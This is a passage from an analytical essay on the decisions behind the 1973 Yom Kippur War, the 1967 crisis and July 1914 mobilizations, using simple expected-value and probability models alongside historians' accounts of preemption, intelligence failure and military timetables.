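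A strike on Syria would also have done nothing directly about the canal, where Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with guided missiles. It might have helped more on the Golan, where Syrian tanks broke through overnight and came within sight of the bridges over the Jordan. But those tanks were Israel's immediate problem there, and Syria could still have sent them after losing its air force. Kissinger's opinion on 23 October was that a strike "would not have changed the outcome in any sense". He had an obvious interest in thinking so, and it goes too far, because a war can have the same outcome with fewer dead. But a strike would probably have saved fewer lives than the phrase "huge advantage" suggests.

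### The political penalty and the military gain

On 6 October the chance of attack, p in Schelling's model, was about 0.99. The value of peace, P, therefore hardly affects the result, because Israel would get peace only one time in a hundred if it waited. The choice depends almost entirely on whether the value of striking first, F, minus the political penalty, A, is greater than the value of being struck, S.

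For the exposed government in the earlier example, P is 100, F is 70 and S is 20. If p is 0.99, waiting is worth 1 + 19.8, or 20.8, so only a penalty above 49.2 for striking first would justify holding back. If the government instead has a wide buffer, which raises S to 50, and enemy missiles and shelters make a strike less useful, which lowers F to 60, then waiting is worth 50.5 at the same p, and any penalty above 9.5 is enough. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government can be almost sure of being attacked and still do better to wait. The loss of American support only has to outweigh what a strike would gain, which may be little, so the government doesn't need to think that loss would be a catastrophe.

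The territory Israel had held since 1967 made waiting less risky. An Egyptian army that crossed the canal and took 10 kilometres of desert would still be far from any Israeli city, whereas in 1967 the same army had been massing on the border. The Golan was a much thinner buffer, which helps explain why Elazar wanted to hit Syria. Israel had also put civilians there. At the 08:05 meeting Dayan suggested evacuating the children. Meir said to do it now, not on the eve of the operation, and Elazar told her that this was the eve of the operation.

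The same territory made a first strike harder to justify abroad. Tsoref explains that Meir, Dayan and in effect the whole cabinet believed the world had tolerated a first strike in 1967 because Israel was small and openly threatened, and would not tolerate one now that its borders lay far from its main population. In the model, the buffer raised both S and A, and both changes favoured waiting.

Confidence in that buffer had affected policy well before October. On 18 April Meir, Dayan and Yisrael Galili, a minister in her inner circle, met Elazar, Zamir and Zeira to discuss warnings of war. Dayan predicted that war would come sooner or later. Kissinger had proposed negotiating a deal that would restore Egypt's sovereignty over the Sinai but keep Israeli troops at key points, perhaps for years. Galili pointed out more than once that such talks might prevent the war. Meir rejected the plan,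 and she, Dayan and Galili agreed to tell the cabinet that war was possible without mentioning that negotiations might avert it.

Kipnis concludes that Meir and Dayan did not want a war but preferred it to accepting the plan. Shalom is less sure that they had a real alternative, because Egypt had not offered the normal relations that Israel demanded, and Washington did not expect progress before the Israeli elections in October. In both accounts, Israel's leaders accepted a growing risk of attack partly because they thought they could withstand one with little loss. When the warning came on 6 October, they could only choose between striking first and waiting to be attacked.

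## Why Egypt attacked in 1973 although it was weaker

By some counts Egypt was the stronger side in 1973. It had nearly 36 million people to Israel's 3 million, and the OSD Historical Office gives it 620 aircraft to Israel's 488 and slightly more tanks. But T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, puts the two economies at about the same size and, in *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), gives Israel the advantage in air power, armour and training. Israeli pilots flew about 200 hours a year, compared with about 70 for Egyptian pilots.

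President Anwar Sadat knew that his army could not destroy Israel's army or even retake all of the Sinai. He thought a limited war could bring about the negotiations that three years of ceasefire had failed to produce.

### Sadat's position after 1970

Sadat became president in September 1970, when Gamal Abdel Nasser died. Nasser had fought the War of Attrition, a long campaign of shelling and raids along the Suez Canal. In January 1970 Israel bombed the Egyptian heartland, and Nasser had to ask Moscow for Soviet crews to defend his cities. The United States arranged a ceasefire in August, which left Israel in the Sinai.

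*The Albatross of Decisive Victory* (Gawrych, 1996), a study for the US Army, explains why Israel was comfortable with this outcome. Israel got over half of its oil from wells in the Sinai, and no foreign government was pressing it hard to withdraw. The United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ease the Cold War and did not want a quarrel over the Middle East. Kissinger also believed that a long stalemate would make the Arabs more moderate and push the Soviets out of the region's diplomacy.

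In July 1972 Sadat expelled the Soviet military advisers, largely as Kissinger had wanted, but Washington was slow to respond. An Egyptian official who attended secret talks with Kissinger in 1973 recalled him warning that Egypt could not win at the negotiating table what it had lost on the battlefield. Burr notes that the American record of their May meeting does not include this warning. Whether or not Kissinger said it, Egypt did face that problem.

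Sadat was also under pressure at home. He had promised that 1971 would be the "year of decision", but the year passed with neither a war nor a settlement. Egyptians were angry about the stalemate, which they called "No War, No Peace", and the economy could not support an army on a war footing for much longer.

### The argument for a small war

When Sadat met his senior commanders in January 1972, most of them wanted to wait and then fight a general war for the Sinai. The war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, told him that army studies predicted 17,000 casualties in crossing the canal, and that Soviet planners expected up to 35,000 in the first four days. Sadiq could not see what Egypt would gain by losing so many men for a strip of desert. Sadat replied that he could not wait the five to ten years needed to prepare for a bigger war, and in October 1972 he dismissed Sadiq.

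Mohamed Heikal, a journalist close to Nasser, had already answered Sadiq's question in a 1969 newspaper article. He distinguished winning a battle from winning a war. If Arab forces pushed the Israeli army back even a few kilometres, he argued, Israelis would begin to doubt that it could protect them, and the United States would have to change its policy.

Sadat's two directives for the war followed the same reasoning, and neither mentioned defeating the Israeli army. On 1 October 1973 he told his new war minister, Ahmad Ismail Ali, to challenge the "Israeli Security Theory", the Egyptian name for Israel's belief that it had no need to bargain because its army could deter any attempt to recover the lost territory. Ismail wanted it on record that the war was limited, so Sadat issued a second directive on 5 October. It ordered the army to end the ceasefire, inflict the greatest possible losses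 and free occupied land in stages, as far as its strength allowed.

A variation on the earlier models shows why such a war can be worth starting. Let P be the value of the existing peace to the weaker state, T the value of talks after a limited war, and D the value of a full defeat. Let s be the chance that outside powers stop the war before it becomes a full defeat. Attacking is worth sT + (1 − s)D, so it pays when

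s > (P − D) / (T − D)

Suppose T is 80 and D is 0. A state that values the existing peace at 60 will attack only if it thinks the chance of a timely rescue is above 0.75. If it values that peace at 20, a chance above 0.25 is enough.

The stronger side can try to deter an attack by making defeat more painful. If D falls from 0 to −20, the threshold for the unhappy state rises from 0.25 to 0.4. D would have to fall to −160 to raise the threshold to 0.75, which raising P from 20 to 60 would also achieve. Military superiority can therefore be a poor deterrent against a state that finds the status quo intolerable, because it makes defeat worse without improving peace.

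The model leaves out the deaths that even a successful limited war would cause, and it assumes that the weaker state can estimate s, although Sadat could only guess at it.

### The plan and what Syria knew

Egypt planned to cross the canal along its length and to take and hold a strip eight to ten kilometres deep. The first troops crossed in hundreds of small boats, carrying anti-tank missiles and rockets because their own tanks could not follow until engineers had built the bridges (CIA analysts, 1975, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). Egypt had piled up earth mounds on its own bank, which Israel thought were observation posts. When the war began, tanks and missile teams appeared on top of the mounds and fired across the water.

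Egypt planned to seize only a shallow strip across the Suez Canal so that anti-aircraft missiles on its own side could protect it. Egypt's air force could not compete with Israel's, but it would not have to if the missiles kept Israeli pilots from attacking the bridgeheads freely. CIA analysts found that the missiles worked mainly by disrupting Israeli attacks, and that Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967. To retake the canal, Israel also had to attack dug-in infantry. It had 293 tanks in the Sinai on 6 October, and about half were out of action within 36 hours.

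Israel also had nuclear weapons, perhaps 20 to 25. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, argues that Egyptian leaders did not expect Israel to use them over the Sinai, partly because of a worldwide taboo on their use. They thought Israel would use them only if its cities or survival were in danger. But Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, said the plan was limited because his army was not capable of anything larger, so Egypt would probably have chosen much the same plan even if Israel had had no nuclear weapons.

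Syria expected a larger war and wanted to recover the Golan Heights in a single offensive. Shazly wrote in his memoirs that Egypt had drawn up plans to advance deeper into the Sinai, to the mountain passes, largely because Syria would not have joined a war that stopped just beyond the canal. The CIA analysts also described a later phase aimed at the passes, but suspected Egypt would have settled for much less.

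Egypt was more open with the United States than with Syria. After the fighting began, Sadat's national security adviser, Hafez Ismail, told Kissinger that Egypt had no plans to advance further. According to the Washington Institute, an American research organization, Nixon and Kissinger considered letting the war end there, with a limited Egyptian victory confirmed by the United Nations. The message suited Sadat because he wanted American mediation, but Syria was fighting on the assumption that Egypt would keep advancing.

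### The advance of 14 October

After crossing the Suez Canal, the Egyptian army stopped for nearly a week. This let Israel concentrate on Syria, and by 10 October Israeli forces had recovered almost all of the Golan and were preparing to advance towards Damascus.

On 14 October Egypt sent its tanks towards the passes, beyond the reliable cover of its missiles. Shazly says he opposed the move for that reason. The attack lasted one day, and Egypt reportedly lost 200 tanks. The CIA analysts thought the attack was poorly planned, and they mention speculation that it was meant to draw Israeli forces away from Syria. If so, it came too late, because Israel had already halted in Syria and begun moving troops south.

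The advance also weakened the defence of the canal. Egypt had sent two armoured divisions across to join the advance, and by 15 October only five widely spaced mechanized brigades and some scattered troops defended the western bank. Israeli forces crossed to that bank that night. They destroyed many of the missile sites, which let Israeli aircraft operate more freely, and by 24 October they had cut off Egypt's Third Army.

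Sadat had come close to the full defeat his plan was meant to avoid. His gamble on outside intervention saved him. Washington wanted influence in Cairo and could not let the Third Army starve without risking a confrontation with Moscow, so it pressed Israel to let food and other non-military supplies through. Within months Israel had withdrawn from the canal, and it later returned all of the Sinai under a peace treaty.

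Egypt's strategy was riskier than its result suggests. If Egypt had misled Syria to get it into the war, it then had to either abandon its ally or give up its cautious plan. If the Israeli government had been more determined, or the American government slower to act, Sadat might have lost his army without getting negotiations.

### When weaker states attack

Paul's *Asymmetric Conflicts* compares six wars begun by the weaker side, including Egypt's in 1973. According to Malin's review, the other five began with Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on Pearl Harbor in 1941, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Pakistan's offensive in Kashmir in 1965 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982. Paul looks for four conditions: a strategy with a limited aim, a short-term military advantage, support from a great power, and domestic politics that favour war. He scores each condition from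 0 to 10, both when these states attacked and when they considered attacking but held back. He concludes that the limited aim seems especially important.

Egypt's strategy had a limited aim, and there is good evidence that it had a military edge that might not last. In September 1973 Sadat told Heikal that if Egypt did not act it would have "missed the bus", because it was at the peak of its strength and would get no more weapons. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) adds that Egypt held back in 1971 largely because promised Soviet arms had not arrived. Egypt and Syria then received 25 battalions of mobile SA-6 missiles in 1972 and 1973.

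Paul's account of the weapons is less reliable in its details. He includes MiG-23 fighters, but Gawrych says the Soviets refused to supply them. He also cites a report that Sadat made his final decision in April 1973, when the first long-range Scud missile arrived, but Gawrych dates the Scuds' arrival to mid-September. The anti-aircraft missiles mattered more to the plan than either.

Great-power support only loosely explains Egypt's attack. Moscow supplied the weapons, but mainly for defence, and it expected Egypt to lose. Sadat told the Soviets of the attack only about three days ahead. He relied at least as much on the United States, Israel's patron, to restrain Israel before it won outright.

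The evidence on domestic pressure is also mixed. The public wanted action, but most of the generals opposed an early war and Sadat was strong enough to dismiss those who resisted, so no pro-war faction forced him to attack. The comparison with 1971 suggests that public anger and the loss of the Sinai gave him the motive, while the missiles determined when he could act on it.

The political scientist Janice Gross Stein puts more weight on Egypt's motive. In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), written with Robert Jervis and Richard Ned Lebow, she argues that Egyptian leaders did not doubt Israel's strength or its will to fight, but looked for a way around that strength because they had come to see inaction as unbearable. Her argument contradicts the usual assumption that a clear threat from a stronger army is enough to keep the peace. It also explains why Israel and the United States, which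 assumed Egypt would not start a war it couldn't win, saw no reason for it to attack.

Evidence from before the war suggests that Sadat found the peace intolerable, including his expulsion of the Soviet advisers and his repeated approaches to Washington. Without such evidence, this explanation would risk being circular, since one can call any peace intolerable after somebody has broken it. Israeli strength still deterred Egypt from attempting a general war, and it probably helped delay a limited one until the missiles were ready.

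### The offers of early 1973

If the status quo was the problem, negotiations might have prevented the war. Kipnis argues that they could have, and that the opportunity came in February 1973, when Hafez Ismail met Kissinger secretly for two days. Ismail said Egypt might accept recognition of its sovereignty over the Sinai in place of an immediate full Israeli withdrawal, and might make an agreement with Israel before Syria and Jordan did. Kissinger told Nixon that he now saw "a glimmer of how we might do it".

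On 9 March Kissinger gave the Israeli ambassador the outline that Meir, Dayan and Galili would discuss in April. Israel would keep troops at key points, Egypt would station troops near the canal, and most of the Sinai between them would be demilitarized. The plan was for Washington and Cairo to agree on the principles by September. Before starting, Kissinger needed to know whether Israel would drop its demand to annex about a third of the peninsula. Meir refused to drop it, and Kissinger put off serious talks until after the Israeli elections in October.

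Kipnis also cites Kissinger's later remark to Meir that the war could have been prevented during 1973. He argues that Sadat would not have attacked during negotiations, because he would have lost the trust of the United States, whose support he wanted. Marwan had also told Israel that diplomatic movement would stop Sadat from giving the final order.

Burr gives a different account, in which Sadat had decided on war four months before the talks and nothing Kissinger said gave him a reason to reverse that decision. In March, Kissinger told Nixon that Ismail's opening positions were no different from Egypt's earlier ones, though Kipnis thinks he wrote this because he knew how firmly Meir was opposed. When Ismail and Kissinger met again in May, Kissinger proposed to proceed step by step, but Ismail feared that Washington would lose interest after the first step.

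A state that has decided to prepare for war can still change its mind. The CIA analysts thought Egypt had seemed ready to attack in April or May 1973 and had apparently waited in the hope that the United Nations or the June summit between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, would produce results. This supports Kipnis's view that a serious diplomatic process could at least have delayed the war.

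It is harder to show that the process would have ended in peace. Kipnis points out that Kissinger's diplomacy after the war followed the outline of March 1973. But by then the war had shaken Israel's confidence in its army, as Sadat intended, so the later success doesn't show that Israel would have accepted the same terms beforehand. Quandt (2023) also warns that the main participants had strong political reasons to slant their accounts. Kissinger's remark to Meir is weak evidence. He began by saying he did not want to accuse anyone, and the words Kipnis quotes do not explain how the war could have been prevented.

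By mid-June, Dayan was willing to accept Egyptian sovereignty over the Sinai in return for security arrangements, provided talks began after the elections. He told the Americans but not his colleagues, and Sadat did not know. On 12 September, Sadat and Assad agreed to attack on 6 October.

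## How military preparations were misread

In 1973, after Sadat and Assad had set the date for their attack, Israeli intelligence officers watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies gather on Israel's borders and decided that war was unlikely. Egypt made a different mistake in May 1967, when it moved its army in response to a false Soviet warning. In July 1914, Germany knew fairly well what the Russian army was doing, but Russia would have taken the same measures whether it meant to defend itself or to attack.

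Of the three crises, only 1967 involved basic information about military preparations that was wrong, and Egypt's own chief of staff corrected it within two days. The crises therefore offer a weaker argument for better intelligence than they appear to.

### Russia's Period Preparatory to War

Russia's army was slower to assemble than Germany's, and its planners wanted to use the days of tension before a war to catch up. By May 1912 a commission under General Alexander Lukomsky had drafted rules for a Period Preparatory to War, and the Tsar approved them in March 1913. According to Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, the Russian general staff estimated at the time that Germany could mobilize against Russia within 12 days. It estimated that Russia needed 13 to 15 days, and that Russian troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia would take 40 days to arrive.

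Once the period began, the army could cancel leave, bring troops back from summer camps, prepare the frontier fortresses and railways, and gather horses. It could also call some reservists to units near the border, ostensibly for training. It still needed a mobilization order to call up the mass of reservists and send the armies to their war positions.

Under the rules, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable. The cabinet then considered their decision and the Tsar confirmed it. This requirement counts against the view that the period was merely a precaution. But on 24 July Russia's ministers were still proposing that the great powers examine the dispute together, so they had probably stopped taking the word "inevitable" literally.

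Russia's Period Preparatory to War began on 26 July 1914 across all of European Russia, including the Warsaw and Vilna districts that faced Germany. German officers noticed at once. General Oskar von Chelius, the Kaiser's military representative at the Tsar's court, reported that troops had broken off their manoeuvres near St Petersburg and that cadets had received their commissions early. He concluded that Russia was preparing to mobilize against Austria-Hungary. Over the next few days, German and Austrian consuls in western Russian cities reported troop movements.

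That evening Sukhomlinov, the war minister, gave the German military attaché, Major Eggeling, his word that Russia had not called up a single reservist or requisitioned a horse. If Austria-Hungary crossed the Serbian border, he said, Russia would mobilize the districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan, but under no circumstances those facing Germany. Eggeling only partly believed him. He thought, roughly correctly, that the Russians sincerely wanted peace and had probably not ordered full mobilization, but that their preparations were already very extensive.

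### Partial mobilization as a signal

On 29 July, Russia called up the four districts that Sukhomlinov had named. Russian ministers hoped that this would frighten Austria-Hungary into stopping, and that the quiet on the German border would show Berlin it had nothing to fear.

Russia's war plan made such a signal hard to send, because both versions of the plan assumed a war with Germany as well. If Germany attacked France first, four Russian armies would face Austria-Hungary and two would face Germany. If Germany turned on Russia, one of the four would move to the German front. In the first version, the southern armies would assemble along a line that began at Ivangorod and Lublin in Russian Poland, which belonged to the Warsaw district. By leaving out Warsaw to reassure Germany, the ministers also left out part of the ground from which Russia meant to attack Austria-Hungary.

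Russia's generals had warned that a partial mobilization would delay a general one. They feared they could not defend Poland if Germany entered the war while 13 army corps were already on the railways. The signal the ministers had chosen depended on the army not being needed for anything else for some weeks.

The signal also looked less limited in Vienna than in St Petersburg. Austria-Hungary was sending much of its army south against Serbia, so 13 Russian corps on its northern border were a serious threat. Germany, which had promised to support Austria-Hungary, understood that the measure was aimed at its ally and objected anyway. So clearer wording from St Petersburg would not have helped much, though Russia's secret preparations around Warsaw and Vilna can't have made the reassurance more convincing.

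The American historian Sean McMeekin argued in *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011) that the Period Preparatory to War was a secret mobilization that gave Russia a head start of several days over everyone else. German writers had long made the same charge. They cited the 280th Infantry Regiment, which they said was at full strength on 28 July and left Kiev by train that day. Russia normally formed regiments with such high numbers only on mobilization, so the example would be good evidence if true, but German writers had an obvious reason to want Russia to have moved first.

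McMeekin's critics answer that he made far too much of the period. Vandenbroeck says so bluntly in *The Real Russian Origins of the First World War* and adds that Berlin and Vienna bear overwhelming responsibility for the war. That may be correct, but it is irrelevant to what the Russian army was doing on 26 July. Better evidence against McMeekin is that the Russian generals spent 29 and 30 July pleading for a general mobilization order. They probably would not have been so desperate for one if they had already been mobilizing fully for four days.

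Russia's preparatory period was not mobilization in the strict sense, but McMeekin is right that Russia did more than it admitted. In the forum on *New Light on 1914?* introduced by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg argues that this duplicity showed that Russian and French leaders knew they were running a risk. Copeland replies that the exact order of the mobilizations is a distraction, because the governments wanted different outcomes to begin with.

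Even if Berlin had been able to see inside every Russian barracks on 29 July 1914 and had known that most reservists were still at home, it would not have known what the Tsar would do with his army once it had assembled. Germany's war plan left little time to find out.

### The Soviet warning of May 1967

Soviet officials told Egypt on 13 May 1967 that Israel was massing about 11 brigades to attack Syria. Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, identifies at least three channels for this warning. Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, heard it in Moscow on his way home from North Korea. The Soviets also passed it to Egyptian intelligence and to the foreign ministry in Cairo.

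*Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (Ekedahl, 1970), a CIA study, draws on an intercepted Egyptian message of the same day. According to the message, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semyonov, had warned of an attack by land and air between 17 and 21 May. Nasser used the warning but ignored most of the advice reported with it, which was to be prepared, stay calm and avoid being drawn into fighting.

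Israel could not have assembled 11 brigades in secret, because it would have had to call up reservists, and it started calling them up only after Egypt had moved. But a smaller attack on Syria was quite plausible. On 7 April Israeli aircraft had shot down six Syrian fighters, and in May Eshkol threatened measures at least as harsh. Tal writes that the government and the army command had been looking for an excuse to hit Syria hard, and that Rabin had hinted at bringing down its regime.

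Egypt also had a reason to be suspicious, because in October 1966 the Soviet Union had accused Israel of massing troops on the same border and a UN investigation had found no evidence for it. Less than a month after the accusation, Egypt and Syria signed a defence pact. A Soviet newspaper repeated the accusation in February 1967.

On 14 May General Muhammad Fawzi, the Egyptian chief of staff, flew to Damascus to see for himself. He wrote in his memoirs that he found no sign of the brigades. Syrian aerial photographs from the previous two days showed the Israelis in their normal positions, and the Syrian army wasn't even on alert. Fawzi reported this to Field Marshal Amer, who showed so little interest that Fawzi began to suspect the brigades were not the real reason for sending the army into the Sinai. Meanwhile, Israel invited the Soviet ambassador to inspect the border, but he did not go.

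Egyptian troops had begun crossing the canal on the day Fawzi left, so his report could not have stopped the first of them. But Nasser expelled the UN force and closed the Straits of Tiran after Fawzi's return. On 22 May, a week after Fawzi found nothing, Nasser still told audiences he had "accurate information" about huge Israeli forces on the Syrian border.

Ekedahl thinks Nasser believed the warning. That was reasonable in 1970, but Fawzi's later account makes it hard to accept that Nasser believed it throughout the crisis. The study gives better reasons for what he did next. Other Arab governments had mocked him for staying passive after the April air battle and for hiding behind UN troops. He probably expected Israel not to fight, so he stood to gain a lot politically at modest risk. Once he had publicly sent his army to save Syria, he could not easily announce that Syria was in no danger.

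### Why Moscow sent the warning

The simplest explanation is that the Soviets made a mistake. Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, told a closed meeting of the party's Central Committee on 20 June 1967 that Moscow had received information about an Israeli plan to attack Syria and had decided to pass it on. Bar-Noi, in *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War*, analyses a Polish copy of the speech. Brezhnev didn't say where the claim about troop concentrations had come from, and he was defending himself after a disaster, so he had good reason to present the warning as sincere. Ekedahl suggests that Israel might have started the rumour in the hope that the Soviets would restrain Syria, but offers no direct evidence.

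A second possibility is that Soviet leaders exaggerated or invented the threat to protect Syria. The regime that had taken power there in 1966 was friendly to Moscow and too weak to face Israel alone. In Bar-Noi's reading of the speech, the Soviets wanted Nasser to mass his army in the Sinai because they thought Israel could not fight on two fronts. They approved of the UN force's removal for the same reason. But Nasser closed the straits without consulting them, which Brezhnev considered a blunder.

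Others believe that Moscow wanted a war. Ginor (2003), in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967*, argues from Warsaw Pact documents and from memoirs that the warning was disinformation, approved at the highest level. In this account, Moscow meant Egypt's response to provoke Israel into striking first, which would give the Soviet Union grounds to intervene against Israel as the aggressor.

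Egyptian minutes of talks in Moscow on 26 May count against this. Kosygin, the Soviet premier, thought Egypt had achieved enough. He told the visiting Egyptian war minister, Shams Badran, "Politically, you prevailed. Militarily you prevailed. What do you want now?" Semyonov privately begged an Egyptian diplomat not to start a war, and the Soviets offered to speed up weapons deliveries only for July and August. Elbahtimy, who also interviewed Badran, concludes that the crisis took Moscow by surprise.

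The minutes are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they date from two weeks after the warning and because a plan that needed Israel to strike first would also have required Egypt to hold its fire. But a government that wanted a war would have had little reason to tell Egypt to be satisfied with what it had, or to delay its weapons deliveries until the summer. The Soviets also did not resupply Egypt during the fighting, and they threatened force only when Israeli troops seemed to be heading for Damascus.

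The Soviet wish to protect Syria explains the most evidence. It fits both the earlier false alarm of October 1966, which had helped to produce a useful alliance, and the advice to stay calm. This explanation holds even if the Soviets didn't know the report was false. They may have believed that Israel was planning a raid and not cared much whether the number of brigades was right.

### What Israel assumed in 1973

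Before October 1973, Israel's military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had either bombers that could reach Israeli airfields, to prevent a repetition of 1967, or long-range missiles that could threaten Israeli cities and so protect Egypt's own. Intelligence officers also believed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called these beliefs "the conception".

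The belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could bomb Tel Aviv was reasonable at first. Israel reportedly based it partly on documents from Marwan, and Egyptian generals such as Sadiq did want to wait for better weapons. The belief became outdated in October 1972, when Sadat dismissed Sadiq and chose a limited war that Egypt could fight under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, without being able to bomb Tel Aviv. Israeli analysts continued to judge the likelihood of war by the number of bombers Egypt had.

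In the spring of 1973 Israel received warnings, some of them from Marwan, that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. Elazar disagreed and put the army on an expensive alert that lasted into the summer. Egypt didn't attack, so Zeira seemed to have been right. That made it harder in the autumn to argue for another alert on similar evidence.

But if the CIA analysts were right that Egypt had only postponed its attack, the spring warnings may have been accurate, and Israeli officials treated the postponement as a false alarm.

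Egypt disguised its final preparations as a large exercise. Its army had held manoeuvres near the canal before, and it had repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home. *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a summary and partial translation from the Center for Israel Education, reports the finding of Israel's postwar commission of inquiry that senior intelligence officers had plenty of warning signs. They explained away the build-up on both fronts, despite its size, because they were committed to the conception.

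King Hussein of Jordan had secretly flown to Israel in September to warn Meir. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union began evacuating the families of its advisers from Egypt and Syria. Dayan told the 08:05 meeting on 6 October that the Americans could not explain the evacuation and saw no preparations for war.

Competent people can see all this and still expect peace. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of war this month at 10 per cent, and another, who trusts the conception, puts it at 1 per cent. Both then learn that the Egyptian army has massed at the canal. If this is twice as likely before a war as before an exercise, the first analyst's estimate rises to 18 per cent and the second's to 2 per cent.

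Next the two analysts learn that Soviet families are leaving. If this is 20 times as likely when war is coming as when it is not, the first analyst now puts the chance of war at 82 per cent, but the second puts it at only 29. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two pieces of news as independent. It still shows why more photographs of tanks at the canal would have changed few minds, since Egypt would have put tanks there whether or not it planned to attack.

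On the morning of the 1973 war, Zeira told Meir that Egypt and Syria could attack at any moment and that "their deployment fits both defense and offense", though there were now signs of an offensive. He had the military facts right, but he thought Sadat had no need to start a war.

The army and the government also assumed that military intelligence would warn them early enough to call up the reserves, and this assumption did at least as much harm. The commission found they had no good reason to expect such a warning. Reservists made up three-quarters of Israel's army, and Elazar needed 24 hours to mobilize them all. When the attack came, Israel had 177 tanks on the Golan Heights against about 1,400 Syrian ones.

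The commission blamed Zeira, Elazar and other officers, and it cleared Meir and Dayan. Many Israelis were outraged, and both leaders soon left office. The commission was probably too lenient with them. In April they had taken the possibility of war seriously enough to agree on what to tell the cabinet about it, so they weren't simply misled by their intelligence service.

### What better observation would have cured

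Observation is most useful against a false report, because someone can check whether the report is true. Several people did check in 1967, but only after Egypt had begun to mobilize. Besides Fawzi's trip, the UN secretary-general, U Thant, reported on 19 May that his observers on the Israeli-Syrian border had seen no build-up, and Nasser closed the straits three days later. An inspection before 14 May might have worked, because Nasser could have left his army where it was without embarrassment. After that date, he would have had to bring it home and admit that he had been fooled. The UN investigation of October 1966 had the advantage of finding nothing before any troops had marched.

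Germany already had a roughly correct picture of Russia's preparations in 1914, and more observation would only have added detail. Russia could have made its limited aim more believable by preparing a real plan for partial mobilization years earlier and by not starting preparations in the Warsaw and Vilna districts on 26 July. Even this might not have been enough, because Germany objected to any Russian mobilization against its ally Austria-Hungary.

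In 1973, Israeli officers misjudged Egypt's intentions even though they could count its tanks across the canal. A government may not be able to observe a rival's AI project that closely. The officers needed someone to ask whether Egypt would still wait for bombers before going to war. After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit whose main task was to argue against the accepted view. Israel could also have called up some reservists whenever Egypt was able to attack at short notice, instead of relying on a prediction of Sadat's intentions. This would have been expensive and would usually have looked like a waste of money, as it did in the summer of 1973.

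## Generals, timetables and the cost of waiting

Keeping reservists under arms whenever war is possible is expensive, but in 1914 and 1967 generals told their governments that waiting would be worse. European generals said in July 1914 that a single lost day could decide a campaign. Israeli generals said in 1967 that their country was losing advantages it needed to survive while diplomacy continued. In her popular history *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman wrote of 1914 that heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Trachtenberg disputes this in the forum introduced by Jervis and colleagues, partly because it excuses politicians of responsibility.

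### What a day was worth in 1914

Joffre gave the most precise estimate. In the last days of July he told the French cabinet that once Germany began preparing, France would lose "ten to twelve miles" (16 to 19 kilometres) of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera collected similar warnings from other capitals. Conrad feared that the Russians would catch his army in Galicia, the Austrian province bordering Russia, before it had finished deploying. A German analyst wrote that an army could hardly ever make up for a lost day. On 1 August officials at the Prussian war ministry were reportedly indignant that Germany had not mobilized on 30 July.

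Joffre probably arrived at his figure of ten to twelve miles because that is about as far as a large army marches in a day. An army needs to assemble out of the enemy's reach, so if the enemy starts a day earlier, it has to assemble about a day's march further back. This reasoning is sensible, but the figure measures the ground an army gives up at the start, which it might win back. The French cabinet was also willing to give up ground to reassure Britain. It pulled the troops back ten kilometres, which by Joffre's rate was as much ground as France would lose by delaying half a day or slightly more.

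Moltke (1914) gave no such figure in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum he sent to Bethmann on 28 or 29 July. He mostly predicted what other governments would do. Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight army corps against Serbia, and Russia was preparing twelve against Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary would therefore have to mobilize the rest of its army before it could safely invade Serbia. A clash with Russia would then be inevitable, Germany would have to mobilize to save its ally, and France would join Russia. He warned only at the end that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day, because its neighbours would soon be able to mobilize faster than it could.

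In this memorandum, Moltke asked Bethmann to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France would risk a war. He did not ask for mobilization. Bethmann could not easily argue with a general about railways, but he was at least as well placed as Moltke to judge what Russia would do for Serbia.

Moltke's alarm had some basis. Drawing on Ulrich Trumpener's research into German military intelligence, Trachtenberg argues that the generals pressed for action mainly because of what they were learning about Russian preparations. They knew roughly how far ahead Russia was, but they couldn't tell from that how much the lead would matter once the fighting began.

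Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes Bethmann's 1918 summary of the army's claim in 1914: war was still possible "without defeat, but not in two years". The warning concerned years, and no railway timetable made it urgent in July. Bethmann had good reason to blame the generals in 1918, but he added that only an understanding with Britain could have prevented the war.

### Pressure on the Tsar

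According to a blog entry, *July 30th, 1914* (2014), the foreign minister in St Petersburg, Sazonov, believed, as did Sukhomlinov and the chief of staff, General Nikolai Yanushkevich, that any further delay in mobilizing risked disaster on the battlefield. That afternoon Sazonov took the soldiers' case to the Tsar at his summer residence on the Baltic.

The Tsar was nervous and irritable. He hoped that his cousin the Kaiser sincerely wanted peace, and he did not want to be responsible for sending thousands of men to their deaths. Sazonov argued that Russia had to meet the war fully armed and in the best possible conditions. Shortly after four the Tsar gave way.

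Yanushkevich had said that if he received the mobilization order again, he would smash his telephone so that the Tsar could not cancel the order as he had the night before. Sazonov rang to tell him that the Tsar had approved it again, and said he could now smash the telephone. Only three days earlier, Sazonov had told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary. Trachtenberg isn't sure he meant it, since talk of compromise would also have bought Russia time to prepare.

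General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that war had been decided on 24 July and that the later telegrams were only theatre. Yet he also thought Russia could have avoided war if other men had been in charge of its army. If he was right on both points, who led the army mattered more than its mobilization timetables.

### Moltke's message to Vienna

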